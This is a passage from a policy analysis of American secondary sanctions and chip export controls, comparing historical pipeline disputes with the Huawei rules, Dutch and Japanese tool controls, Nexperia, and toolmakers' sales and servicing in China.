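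Germany's government protested but did not order Allseas to continue, and could hardly have done so, since Allseas was not a German company. The EU did not use its blocking law, partly because Poland and the Baltic states opposed the pipeline themselves. In January 2021 the German state of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern set up a foundation, financed mostly by the pipeline's Russian-owned operating company, which could buy parts and services on behalf of companies that feared American penalties.

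Russia replaced Allseas with slower vessels of its own, one of which it brought from the Pacific coast. Work did not resume until December 2020. Congress then extended the threat to companies that insured or certified the project. Zurich Insurance and DNV, a Norwegian certification company, withdrew, but Russia finished the pipeline in September 2021, about twenty months after Allseas left.

Washington penalised some of the Russian ships and their owners, but in May 2021 the Biden administration waived penalties on Nord Stream 2 AG, the pipeline's operating company, and its German chief executive. Biden said the pipeline was almost complete and sanctions would damage relations with Europe. In July Germany promised to take action if Russia used energy as a weapon.

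Germany suspended approval of the Nord Stream 2 pipeline on 22 February 2022, two days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the United States sanctioned the operating company on 23 February. The pipeline had not yet delivered any gas to customers. If Allseas had finished it in early 2020, Germany might have been using the gas for two years by then. The threat against Allseas did not stop construction, but it delayed the pipeline long enough that Germany could still refuse to open it.

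### Comparing the cases

| | Soviet pipeline, 1982 | Toshiba and Kongsberg, 1987 | Cuba and Iran–Libya laws, 1996 | Nord Stream 2, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied governments' view | Opposed the controls | Had already accepted them | Opposed the laws | Germany opposed the law; Poland and the Baltic states opposed the pipeline |
| Business at stake | Contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, in a recession | A $17 million sale | Total's $2 billion gas project | The last 6 percent of the pipeline |
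| Companies' response | Most delivered | Evaded the rules, then apologised | Some gave way; Total invested | Allseas stopped within a day |
| Possible substitute | French rotors, Japanese pipelayers, Soviet turbines | Not needed; the sale went through | Not needed; Total stayed | Russian ships |
| Penalty | Imposed, narrowed in about a week, lifted in November | Three-year bans | Mostly suspended or waived | Imposed on Russian ships, waived for the operating company |
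| Result | Pipeline built, perhaps a year late | Machines already delivered | Investment continued | Pipeline finished about twenty months after Allseas left |

How a dispute ended depended most on whether the home government agreed with Washington. In the Toshiba case, Washington got lasting changes in allied law because Japan and Norway already agreed that the machines should not have gone to the Soviet Union. In 1982 and 1996, it asked governments to give up trade they thought harmless or useful, and got only studies and statements. On chips, the Dutch and Japanese governments are somewhere in between, because they already restrict advanced tools but have not accepted the American view of servicing and older machines.

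Allseas gave in to American pressure without any government's consent, as Total did in 2018. Both had little left to lose on their projects and a great deal to lose elsewhere. AEG-Kanis was in the opposite position, and it delivered its turbines even though Washington had already punished French, Italian and British companies. ASML is vulnerable, as Allseas was, because it depends on American parts, but the Chinese business it would have to give up is much closer in importance to AEG-Kanis's contract than to what Allseas gave up.

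Whether a company's compliance mattered for more than a year or two depended on whether another supplier could replace it. Russia had ships that could lay the last stretch of pipe after Allseas stopped. Alsthom could have made the rotors, although Weinberger was probably right that it needed time, and Komatsu was already selling pipelayers. China has no replacement for new DUV immersion machines if ASML and Nikon both stop selling them, so their compliance could cause a longer delay than Allseas's did. For etching and deposition machines, where Chinese toolmakers are stronger, a delay of one or two years is more realistic.

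The threat against Allseas worked partly because a ship can stop laying pipe at once. In 1982, almost six months passed between the ban on American companies and its extension to their licensees, which gave the Soviets time to line up alternatives and European governments time to organise. Reagan also applied the new rule to contracts already signed, so those governments could defend the sanctity of contracts as well as their own trade. A delivered chipmaking machine, like a finished pipeline, is already in the buyer's hands, but its servicing can stop as abruptly as pipelaying, so a threat against servicing could take effect sooner than one against new orders.

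ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* argues that the 2026 dispute differs from 1982 because Washington has spent years negotiating and the allies now risk company profits rather than their energy security. The allies have had more notice this time, but the point about profits is weaker for the Netherlands. ASML is the country's most valuable company, so a threat to its business is also a national concern.

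### Few cases, and famous ones

Four cases are too few to show how often penalties work, and they differ in too many ways to show which factor decided each outcome. People also remember these disputes because they became public quarrels, whereas quiet compliance leaves little record. The selection therefore exaggerates how often governments, and perhaps companies, defy penalties.

A less famous episode partly answers the objection, because Washington got one ally's consent and the companies complied, yet the Soviet Union still got the goods. In October 1962 three West German steel companies agreed to sell the Soviet Union $28 million of large-diameter pipe for an oil pipeline. The United States wanted a formal Western embargo but got only an informal NATO resolution, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by the Congressional Research Service. West Germany's government barred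 the companies from fulfilling the contracts. The government nearly fell as a result, after its members walked out of parliament to prevent a vote against the ban.

Britain treated the resolution as non-binding and kept selling pipe. Italy decided the resolution did not apply to existing contracts, and Japan and Sweden also continued to supply pipe. The Soviet Union made no pipe of this type in 1961 but was producing 600,000 tons a year by 1965, though of somewhat lower quality. It finished the pipeline slightly late and increased its oil exports as planned.

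The three German companies cut back their operations, and the Soviet Union sued them. Angela Stent, a historian of West German trade with Moscow, said in 1982 that the Germans still brought up the episode and would not again give up business while their competitors went ahead. The Dutch government would face the same risk of losing business to a competitor if it stopped ASML from selling immersion machines to China while Japan let Nikon continue.

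## Direct evidence: how foreign chip companies have responded to American rules since 2020

The closest test of an American rule on foreign chip companies began in 2020, when Washington tried to cut off Huawei, China's largest telecoms equipment maker, from its chip suppliers. No allied government had passed a matching law, so the suppliers had to decide for themselves whether to comply. When Washington began restricting chipmaking tools in 2022, it mostly negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments instead.

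### The Huawei rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. The listing covered only goods already under American jurisdiction, so TSMC kept making chips that Huawei designed. On 15 May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to those chips. The rule covered a chip if even one essential machine or program used to make it was of specified American origin (Cleary Trade Watch, 2020). BIS intended to refuse licences, so a foreign factory had to give up either American technology or Huawei's business.

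Huawei could still buy standard chips from companies such as Taiwan's MediaTek, because the May rule covered only chips Huawei had designed. On 17 August BIS extended the rule to sales of other companies' chips. It also listed 38 more Huawei affiliates and let a temporary licence expire, according to Best, Dayanim and colleagues (2020) in *Commerce Simplifies—but Expands—the Foreign Direct Product Rule for Huawei*.

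| Supplier | Huawei's importance to it | Response in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC (Taiwan) | Second-largest customer, 14 percent of 2019 sales | Took no new orders from 15 May and planned no shipments after 14 September |
| MediaTek (Taiwan) | One of its largest customers | Applied for a US licence |
| Macronix (Taiwan) | Third-largest customer | Applied, though its chairman expected no approval before the US election |
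| Samsung and SK Hynix (South Korea) | Buyer of their memory chips | Applied, and prepared to stop by 15 September |
| SMIC (China) | Customer for its chipmaking | Applied for a US licence |

TSMC's chairman told investors that it was "complying fully", according to Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020). Caixin's *Major Chipmakers Seek U.S. Approval to Supply Huawei* (2020) reports that chipmakers applied to BIS for permission to keep supplying the company. Samsung and SK Hynix prepared to stop without waiting for an answer, ETNews reported. SMIC's application is the most striking, because a Chinese company whose factories relied on American machines was asking Washington for permission to supply another Chinese company.

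TSMC gave up 14 percent of its sales to protect the other 86 percent, so under the compliance inequality, complying made financial sense if its managers put the chance of a penalty above about 16 percent. The actual cost was lower because other customers wanted the factory space. TSMC's revenue in the last quarter of 2020, the first without Huawei, was about $12.7 billion, about 22 percent more than a year earlier. ASML earns a much larger share of its revenue in China and could not count on replacing those sales as quickly.

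The rule gave Huawei time to stockpile. Chips already in production on 15 May could ship until 14 September, according to WilmerHale's *Commerce Department Escalates US-China Technology Competition, Targeting Huawei Again* (2020). Suppliers hurried to fill Huawei's orders, and between June and August revenue rose 26 percent at TSMC and 31 percent at MediaTek, although demand for 5G phones explains some of the increase. A deadline announced in advance for chipmaking tools would give Chinese fabs the same opportunity.

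### What happened to Huawei's phones

Huawei shipped 240.6 million phones in 2019, 188.5 million in 2020 and 35 million in 2021, according to PhoneArena's *U.S. bans lead to a decline of over 81%*. The last drop overstates the damage because Huawei had sold its Honor brand to free it from the restrictions, and Honor shipped 39.8 million phones in 2021. Together the two shipped about 75 million, 60 percent fewer than Huawei shipped in 2020.

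Losing Google's apps after the 2019 listing also hurt Huawei's sales abroad. Sales in China better show the effect of the chip shortage, because China bans most of those apps anyway. Canalys' *China smartphone market declines 11% in 2020* (2021) counted 18.8 million Huawei and Honor phones shipped there in the last quarter of 2020, down 44 percent from 33.3 million a year earlier. The whole market shrank by only 4 percent, and Oppo, Vivo, Apple and Xiaomi each grew by at least 20 percent.

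Huawei shrank in 2021 but was in no danger of failing. Its total revenue fell 29 percent and its consumer revenue halved, according to TechNode (2022), but revenue from telecoms operators fell only 7 percent. Net profit rose 76 percent, probably in large part because of the money from selling Honor.

Washington also made exceptions. In November 2020 it let the American company Qualcomm sell 4G phone chips to Huawei, and Huawei's P50 flagship phones of 2021 ran on a Qualcomm chip without 5G. Some foreign suppliers of displays and camera sensors reportedly got licences too. Still, a Taiwanese company that had given up Huawei's most valuable orders could see an American company selling Huawei the main processor for its phones.

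Foreign chipmakers' refusal to supply Huawei held the company back for about three years. In August 2023 it released a 5G phone with an advanced chip that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made on DUV immersion machines. The phone showed that a rule on chips cannot last without controls on the machines that make them.

### Seagate kept selling

Only three companies make hard disk drives. Western Digital, an American company, and Japan's Toshiba stopped selling them to Huawei when the August 2020 rule took effect. Seagate, which is based in California and incorporated in Ireland, announced that September that it would keep selling to Huawei. Its finance chief told investors that he saw no particular restriction on doing so, according to Quartz.

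Thompson Hine (2023) explains that Seagate had checked only the last stage of its manufacturing for American technology, although the rule applied to the whole process. BIS (2023) found that by September 2021 Seagate had sent Huawei about 7.4 million drives, worth $1.1 billion, without a licence. As its rivals complied, the Huawei market became more valuable to Seagate, which became Huawei's only source. Huawei signed a three-year agreement that gave Seagate priority over other suppliers, and Seagate extended more than $1 billion of credit so that Huawei could buy more.

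In April 2023 BIS fined Seagate $300 million, which it said was more than twice the company's estimated profit on the sales, putting that profit below $150 million. A company that stood to gain $150 million and risked a $300 million fine would expect to profit from breaking the rule if its chance of being caught was below half. Seagate could also pay the fine over five years, at $15 million a quarter. The stronger threat was a five-year ban on receiving American exports, which BIS suspended on condition that Seagate paid on time and completed three audits.

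The case shows that a company's nationality is a poor guide to whether it will comply. It also shows that punishment can be slow even when the violation is open. Seagate told investors about the sales from the start, but BIS did not act until nineteen months after the last one.

### Foreign chips still reached Huawei

TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. In October 2024 it discovered that chips it had made for another customer had ended up with Huawei. It stopped shipping to that customer and told the American and Taiwanese governments, according to a Taiwanese official cited by Fortune (2024). The buyer under investigation was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Its TSMC-made chip matched one inside the Ascend 910B, a Huawei AI processor, according to The Japan Times (2025). Unnamed sources in the same article said TSMC could have to pay $1 billion or more to settle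 the American investigation, about 1 percent of its 2024 revenue.

A year later the research firm TechInsights took apart several of Huawei's newer Ascend 910C processors and concluded that TSMC had made the main chips inside. The firm also found older high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Neither Korean company necessarily broke the rules, because until December 2024 both could legally sell such memory to Chinese buyers other than Huawei.

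A chip factory makes thousands of designs for hundreds of customers, and it can turn away a banned customer but still make that customer's chips if a front company places the order. Since January 2025 American rules have therefore presumed that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless the factory can show otherwise. In November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways to rebut that presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TSMC and its competitors now have to do much of the investigating.

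### Other Chinese companies on the Entity List

Huawei is unusually large, so a wider sample is useful. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, used company accounts from 2012 to 2024 to compare Chinese companies before and after Washington listed them with similar unlisted companies. Listing cut revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and total assets by 36 percent. It had no significant effect on the solvency ratio, a measure of whether a company can meet its debts. They conclude that listing makes Chinese companies smaller but does not, on average, drive them out of business.

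That conclusion rests on only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese companies on the list, because the rest lacked enough data. Each company needed at least three years of accounts after its listing, which excluded any that collapsed quickly or were listed after 2022. This filter may partly explain the finding about survival. Albertson and colleagues also could not observe whether listed companies moved business to new, unlisted ones, which would look like a fall in revenue.

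According to a study that Albertson and colleagues cite, Chinese companies that lost American suppliers offset the loss by forming new ties with Chinese and other non-American suppliers. Huawei could not do the same with Asian chipmakers after August 2020. The comparison suggests that extending the rules to foreign-made goods prevented substitution that a listing alone could not, although the 58 percent fall in revenue implies that the replacements were far from perfect. The listed companies also had reason to develop their own technology. Albertson and colleagues cite another study, which found that Chinese companies exposed to a 2007 American rule on military-related exports raised their research spending by about half.

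### How the Dutch and Japanese controls came about

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. It also barred American citizens and residents from helping advanced Chinese fabs without a licence. Within days, the Dutch company ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. This ban affected ASML so quickly because it applied to people rather than machines.

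The United States asked the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict exports of the machines themselves. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish its terms. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment on 23 July, and the Netherlands did the same on 1 September for its more advanced DUV immersion machines and some deposition tools. Neither government named China as the target.

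In October 2023 Washington extended US law to two older ASML immersion models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, by reducing the de minimis threshold to zero for those going to advanced Chinese fabs. The zero threshold did not apply if the exporting country controlled the machine itself. In September 2024 the Netherlands began requiring its own licences for both models, and from then on ASML applied to the Dutch government instead of the American one.

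This sequence is the best evidence that extending American jurisdiction can lead a government to align its law. The Dutch could end an American claim over a Dutch product by controlling its export themselves. Dutch officials would then decide each application, so the new law guaranteed a licence requirement but not the refusals Washington wanted. The Dutch also faced other pressure, as press reports in July 2024 said Washington was considering applying the foreign direct product rule to ASML and Tokyo Electron.

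| Government | What it matched | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Extreme ultraviolet machines (2019), advanced immersion machines (2023), two older models (2024), some inspection tools (2025) | Most servicing; a ban on all tools for particular fabs |
| Japan | 23 kinds of equipment (2023) | Most servicing; a ban on all tools for particular fabs |
| Taiwan | Listed Huawei and SMIC under its own export law (June 2025) | Did so five years after TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei |
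| South Korea | No comparable package in 2023 | Its companies answered mainly to American rules |

The Dutch and Japanese governments can control some goods outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, as their 2023 measures showed by going beyond its lists. CSIS argues that they cannot, but its claim that further controls would need slow and difficult legislation is more plausible. EU countries still make and enforce their own export controls, so China can retaliate against the Netherlands alone.

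The December 2024 US rule on chipmaking tools exempted countries "capable of imposing such controls themselves" (Suri 2026, *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*). The exemption left out South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel. It also did not cover high-bandwidth memory, so Samsung and SK Hynix had to stop selling controlled memory to China unless they got a licence.

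Washington was thus strictest with countries whose toolmakers mattered least to China's most advanced fabs, and most patient with the Netherlands and Japan, whose cooperation it needed most. It may have trusted them to act, or feared the consequences of a dispute. Suri judges that, despite heavy pressure, the Biden administration's diplomacy did not achieve full alignment, especially on servicing.

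South Korea's companies also had a reason to cooperate. Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory fabs in China, and in 2022 the United States exempted them from the tool rules. It later replaced the open-ended exemption with yearly approvals, and CSIS notes that the companies have one-year waivers to import foreign DUV machines into China. Because Washington can withdraw these waivers, they are both a reward and a threat.

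### The affiliates rule and Nexperia

The affiliates rule of September 2025 extended the restrictions on listed companies to any company they own by half or more. It almost immediately affected Nexperia, a company in an allied country. Nexperia is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen and makes simple chips used in nearly every car. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024, so American restrictions would apply to Nexperia too.

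On 30 September, a day after the rule took effect, the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law to take control of Nexperia's main decisions. An Amsterdam court then suspended its Chinese chief executive. The minister cited serious management failings and the risk that Europe would lose the technology. But court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that replacing the chief executive would help Nexperia win an exemption. CSIS concludes that the American pressure led "in part" to the seizure, which seems fair.

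China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packages most of the chips the company makes in Europe. Car manufacturers ran short of chips, and Honda had to shut down plants in Mexico. Much of the harm fell on companies with no part in the dispute, and a government has to consider that harm even if the company does not.

BIS then suspended the rule on 10 November for a year as part of a trade deal with China (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*). Nine days later the Dutch minister suspended his own order. The Netherlands had taken over a company and suffered Chinese retaliation, partly because of an American rule that lasted about six weeks. The next time Washington asks the Dutch to move quickly, they will have reason to wait and see whether the rule lasts.

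BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) has since kept the suspension in place until 10 January 2027. China matched the move on 9 November, extending the suspension of its export controls on 16 American organisations by two months. Its Commerce Ministry linked the decision to the latest round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Two weeks later, China also extended the suspension of its ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials until 27 January 2027, according to 王's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

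The affiliates rule has become a bargaining item in talks between Washington and Beijing. For a foreign company, p, the probability of a penalty, then depends less on its own conduct than on how those talks are going. The same could happen to a threat against ASML. If American officials might drop the threat in exchange for Chinese minerals, the company has a reason to delay leaving China.

### Washington sells chips to China itself

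The United States argues that its allies should match its controls because China's access to AI computing endangers them all. Its own licensing decisions have weakened that argument. Nvidia designed the H20, a slower AI chip, to fit under the limits on sales to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked those sales by requiring a licence, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. The administration reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China. A later deal covered the H200, which is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20 by total processing performance.

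A Dutch minister could reasonably ask why ASML should give up sales to keep China from making AI chips when the United States sells China better ones and takes a share of the money. By Martin's standard, the licences for those sales also make Washington look less serious.

A coherent American reply is that Washington should sell AI chips to China but ban sales of lithography machines. An AI chip wears out or falls behind within several years and cannot make another chip, whereas a lithography machine produces chips for decades. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued in July 2025 that selling chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

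The reply's weakness is that selling machines to China also makes it dependent on the seller. CSIS makes this argument about exports in general. It says the United States and its allies lose leverage over China as they sell it less, and that each new restriction speeds up China's efforts to replace them as suppliers. Whether that applies to machines depends on how soon Chinese toolmakers could replace ASML. If they are many years away, a ban does more damage to China than the lost leverage is worth, but if they are close, ASML would give up the sales for little gain.

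Grunewald estimates that deliveries have been small so far, and Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. The licences have probably weakened Washington's argument more than its controls.

Washington has also weakened its ability to persuade other countries. According to CSIS, BIS has restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings, cut back contacts with foreign governments and lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier agreements. Negotiation produced the 2023 controls, and it requires people who understand both the chipmaking machines and the other country's law.

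### Renting chips abroad: the November 2026 rule

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. It formally withdrew most of it in November 2026, when BIS issued a narrower rule on foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the new rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's Jensen Huang. BIS (2026) said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the text, and that its purpose was to stop Chinese companies from using remote access to get around limits on physical shipments.

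Since 19 November a company anywhere in the world has needed an American licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. Morrison Foerster explains that operators must add together data centres they have linked to work as one, and cannot rely on the de minimis threshold.

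The rule also applies to chips the operator already has. For example, if a Malaysian data centre bought 2,000 H100s for local customers and now wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for the change of use, even if it played no part in the original export. Operators that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. BIS warns that those that don't will "face future export restrictions".

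That warning is effectively a secondary penalty, since Malaysia has not forbidden the rentals but the United States is threatening to withhold the next shipment of chips. The operators' incentives resemble those of Huawei's suppliers in 2020. An operator with American, European or local customers needs new Nvidia chips to retain them, so it will probably drop its Chinese clients or keep them below the limit. An operator that serves only Chinese companies has less reason to comply, since it can keep renting out its existing chips until they become obsolete.

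Operators could also try to divide a Chinese customer's work among separate companies that each stay below 760 H100s. Whether BIS could detect this depends on what the operators know about one another and tell BIS. There may also be legal disputes, because Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of past rentals open to challenge. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and the 90 days run out on 17 February.

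## Sales figures: how far allied suppliers have filled the gap in China

Since October 2022 American toolmakers have been barred from supplying China's advanced fabs, while Dutch and Japanese rivals could still sell those fabs most of their tools. If the rivals took over the lost business, the controls reduced American companies' revenue while doing little harm to China. The companies' accounts can help check this, but they combine sales that replaced American tools with several other kinds of sales.

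### Toolmakers' revenue from China

The figures below are rounded and come from the companies' annual reports, except ASML's 2025 entry, which uses CSIS's estimate of a 27 percent share. Each cell gives revenue from China and, in brackets, China's share of total revenue. Fiscal years end in October for Applied Materials, June for Lam Research and KLA, and March for Tokyo Electron, so Tokyo Electron's 2024 figures mostly cover calendar 2023.

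| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | €2.7bn (15%) | €2.9bn (14%) | €7.3bn (26%) | €10.2bn (36%) | €8.8bn (27%) |
| Tokyo Electron | ¥0.4tn (28%) | ¥0.6tn (28%) | ¥0.5tn (24%) | ¥0.8tn (44%) | ¥1.0tn (42%) |
| Applied Materials | $7.5bn (33%) | $7.3bn (28%) | $7.2bn (27%) | $10.1bn (37%) | $8.5bn (30%) |
| Lam Research | $5.1bn (35%) | $5.4bn (31%) | $4.5bn (26%) | $6.3bn (42%) | $6.2bn (34%) |
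| KLA | $1.8bn (26%) | $2.7bn (29%) | $2.9bn (27%) | $4.2bn (43%) | $4.0bn (33%) |

All five companies sold much more to China in 2024 than in 2022, including the three American ones, whose combined sales rose by about a third. ASML's sales more than tripled. If allied companies had simply taken over American business, American sales should have fallen.

Press reports often give a higher figure for China's share of ASML's sales. HardverFokusz.hu's *ASML* (2026), a Hungarian trade report, gives 33 percent for 2025, but that number continues a series that counts only new machines, not servicing. The share also varies widely by quarter. It rose from 27 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 42 percent in the third, according to the market research firm TrendForce.

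In October 2025 ASML (2025) told investors to expect a significant fall in Chinese sales in 2026. China's share has fallen to about 20 percent of this year's expected sales, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. But ASML now forecasts total sales of €44 billion to €45 billion for 2026, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026), which puts its expected Chinese sales at about €8.9 billion, roughly what it earned there in 2025. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in July that he had kept the 20 percent forecast while raising the total, and so expected more from China than he had in January, according to TMTPost's *阿斯麦CFO：2026年中国大陆市场销售额占比预计维持在20%左右* (2026).

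China's share of ASML's quarterly sales looks lower than a fifth. The Chinese opinion column *阿斯麦在中国销售额由40%降至14%，荷兰领导人真急了* (邱, 2026) gives 19 percent for the first quarter and 14 percent for the second. ASML (2026) reported total sales of €8.8 billion and €9.3 billion for those quarters, so its sales from China would be about €3 billion in the first half. For China's share to reach a fifth for the year, it would need to be about 22 percent in the second half.

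The AI chip boom may have reduced what ASML would lose by leaving China. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that planned output for 2027 and 2028 will not meet demand, so other customers might buy some of the machines that China no longer could. Those sales would lower R in the compliance inequality. With 2026 sales of €44.5 billion, a fifth of them in China, and the earlier assumption of €2 billion in sales lost to retaliation, ASML would do better to leave if it thinks the chance of a full penalty is above 0.31. If it could resell half of the Chinese orders elsewhere, the threshold would fall to 0.18.

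The second number is probably too low, because the shortage is likely to be worst for extreme ultraviolet machines. China cannot buy those anyway, and ASML cannot easily switch orders from one kind of machine to the other. But Peter Wennink, Fouquet's predecessor, also played down the cost of losing China, saying customers would build the fabs somewhere else.

### Which sales count as backfilling

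A sale is backfilling, in the strict sense, if a foreign company wins an order that an American rival could have filled if American rules had allowed it. For example, if Tokyo Electron sells SMIC South an etching machine that Lam is barred from selling it, the sale counts as long as Lam would otherwise have had a real chance of winning the order. If Tokyo Electron sells the same machine to a fab that makes car chips, and Lam was free to bid, the sale does not count.

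ASML's lithography sales almost never replace American sales, because no American company makes a rival machine. They still matter to Washington, since a fab that has lost its American etchers but still has working Dutch scanners can keep making chips.

Stockpiling and demand for older chips explain much of ASML's rise. ASML said the 2023 jump happened because it had been filling fewer than half of its Chinese orders and could catch up when customers elsewhere postponed theirs. After the 2023 Dutch licence requirement took effect, Chinese orders for two of ASML's better immersion models fell to zero. Orders for the older NXT:1980i, which most Chinese fabs could still buy, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024.

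| Share of ASML's machines sold to China, by number | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry lithography, an older and less precise kind | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

Seventy percent of the roughly 130 immersion machines ASML sold in 2024 is about 90. HardverFokusz.hu reports that Chinese companies spent about $13 billion on DUV machines in 2024 and 2025 and have stockpiled an estimated 300 or more. It does not explain the estimate, but a buyer who expects a ban would stockpile. Chinese companies put other machines straight into use making ordinary chips. The Chinese columnist Qiu writes that Chinese chipmakers account for 77 percent of the world's new capacity in 2026 for making older chips on standard 300-millimetre wafers.

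### What the House committee found

*Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the bipartisan House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, provides the best public evidence on who sold to whom. It uses sales data that the committee obtained from all five toolmakers. China spent $38 billion with them in 2024, which was 39 percent of their revenue and 66 percent more than in 2022. State-owned companies accounted for 69 percent of that spending.

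The committee then separated out sales to Chinese companies that were on an American restricted list when they made the purchase. The three American toolmakers sold these companies $786 million of equipment in 2024, 56 percent less than in 2022, which implies a drop of about $1 billion. Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion, more than triple the two suppliers' combined total in 2022.

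This pattern looks like backfilling, and the committee says it frustrated the purpose of the controls. But the sales that American companies could have lost to these two rivals are much smaller than the total suggests. ASML's part is mostly lithography, whereas Tokyo Electron competes directly with the American companies. Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion is therefore a rough ceiling on replaced sales to listed buyers in 2024, about 3 percent of what China spent with the five toolmakers. It is a ceiling because Tokyo Electron would have won some of those orders in open competition. However, the committee did not collect data from smaller allied toolmakers, such as Japan's SCREEN or the Dutch company ASM International, which may also have replaced some American sales.

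Part of the tripling comes from a change in which buyers count as restricted. Washington put the memory maker YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022, so a Tokyo Electron sale to YMTC that November counts as unrestricted and an identical sale in January counts as restricted. The same change should have raised the American figure, but that figure fell, so the American decline is more convincing than the allied increase. The committee also counts buyers on two lists, kept by the Treasury and the Pentagon, that do not themselves stop American companies from exporting.

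A comparison in the same document avoids some of these problems. It covers toolmakers' sales to every Chinese company that Washington had listed by February 2025, including sales made before the listing. In 2024 two of the American toolmakers together earned 20 percent of their worldwide revenue from these companies, but only 2 percent from those already listed at the time of sale. For ASML and Tokyo Electron the figures were 19 and 9 percent. Both sides depended on these customers about equally, but the Americans earned a much smaller share of their revenue from them after they were listed.

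When Washington restricted sales to a Chinese company, American suppliers sometimes sold more to other Chinese companies instead of losing the business to foreign rivals. Lam's sales to companies that were already listed fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024, while its sales to companies that Washington would list by February 2025 rose by $2 billion. Several of the companies listed later belonged to a network of fabs linked to Huawei. The committee thinks Lam may have moved sales from restricted fabs to their substitutes, which was legal at the time.

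Washington also allowed some sales. Between 2021 and 2024, one toolmaker asked the Commerce Department for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates, and the department approved 110 and refused 22. Another toolmaker applied for 66 and received 39. The committee believes these licences were very likely for less advanced equipment.

ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted companies fell slightly in early 2025, after Washington added several large Chinese customers to its lists in December 2024. No Dutch or Japanese law required the two suppliers to sell less. The committee could not tell whether they had become more careful or had only postponed deliveries.

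To isolate replaced sales properly, a researcher would need to know who bid for each order, who could not bid, and who won. The committee had sales by customer and year, which come closer to this than anything the companies publish. It also took a position on the policy, since it recommends extending the foreign direct product rule to allied tools if allied governments do not act.

### Servicing: American engineers left, allied engineers stayed

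A fab needs support from its toolmaker every week, not only when it buys a machine. American engineers need a licence to work in China's advanced fabs, while Dutch and Japanese engineers are still allowed to maintain most of their companies' machines there.

ASML's worldwide revenue from maintaining and upgrading installed machines reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 28 percent of its sales, according to Huxiu's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026). The company runs a repair centre in Beijing. In 2023 and 2024 it applied for American licences to send items to its own Chinese repair subsidiaries and to SwaySure and SiEn, two chipmakers in Huawei's network. The Commerce Department had approved none of the applications that the House committee saw. Some of ASML's parts evidently ship from the United States, so Washington already controls some of the servicing without any new rule, but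 parts shipped from the Netherlands still get through.

Allied engineers also help keep Chinese fabs running, and McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its immersion machines working without ASML. An immersion machine has to line up each layer of a chip with the one below to within a few nanometres, and its lasers and optics wear out. As the alignment drifts, more chips fail. SMIC's most advanced chips need several exposures for a single layer, so small errors would ruin them well before they ruined car chips made on the same model of machine.

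The opposing case rests on events after October 2022, when Applied Materials, Lam and KLA withdrew their engineers from YMTC and SMIC. Neither chipmaker stopped production, and less than a year later SMIC was making the processor for Huawei's 5G phone. According to press reports in late 2025, Chinese fabs were improving older ASML machines with second-hand parts and independent engineers.

McGuire has the stronger argument on lithography, because ASML's engineers never left, so the American withdrawal tested only the other tools. But "could not keep them working" may mean a slow decline. If a fab has 40 immersion machines, strips broken ones for parts, and loses a tenth of its machines each year to failures it cannot repair locally, 29 are still running after three years. If it loses three-tenths each year, 14 are. ASML presumably has a good idea of the real rate, but outsiders do not. The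 stockpile also matters, because each spare machine can supply a complete set of parts.

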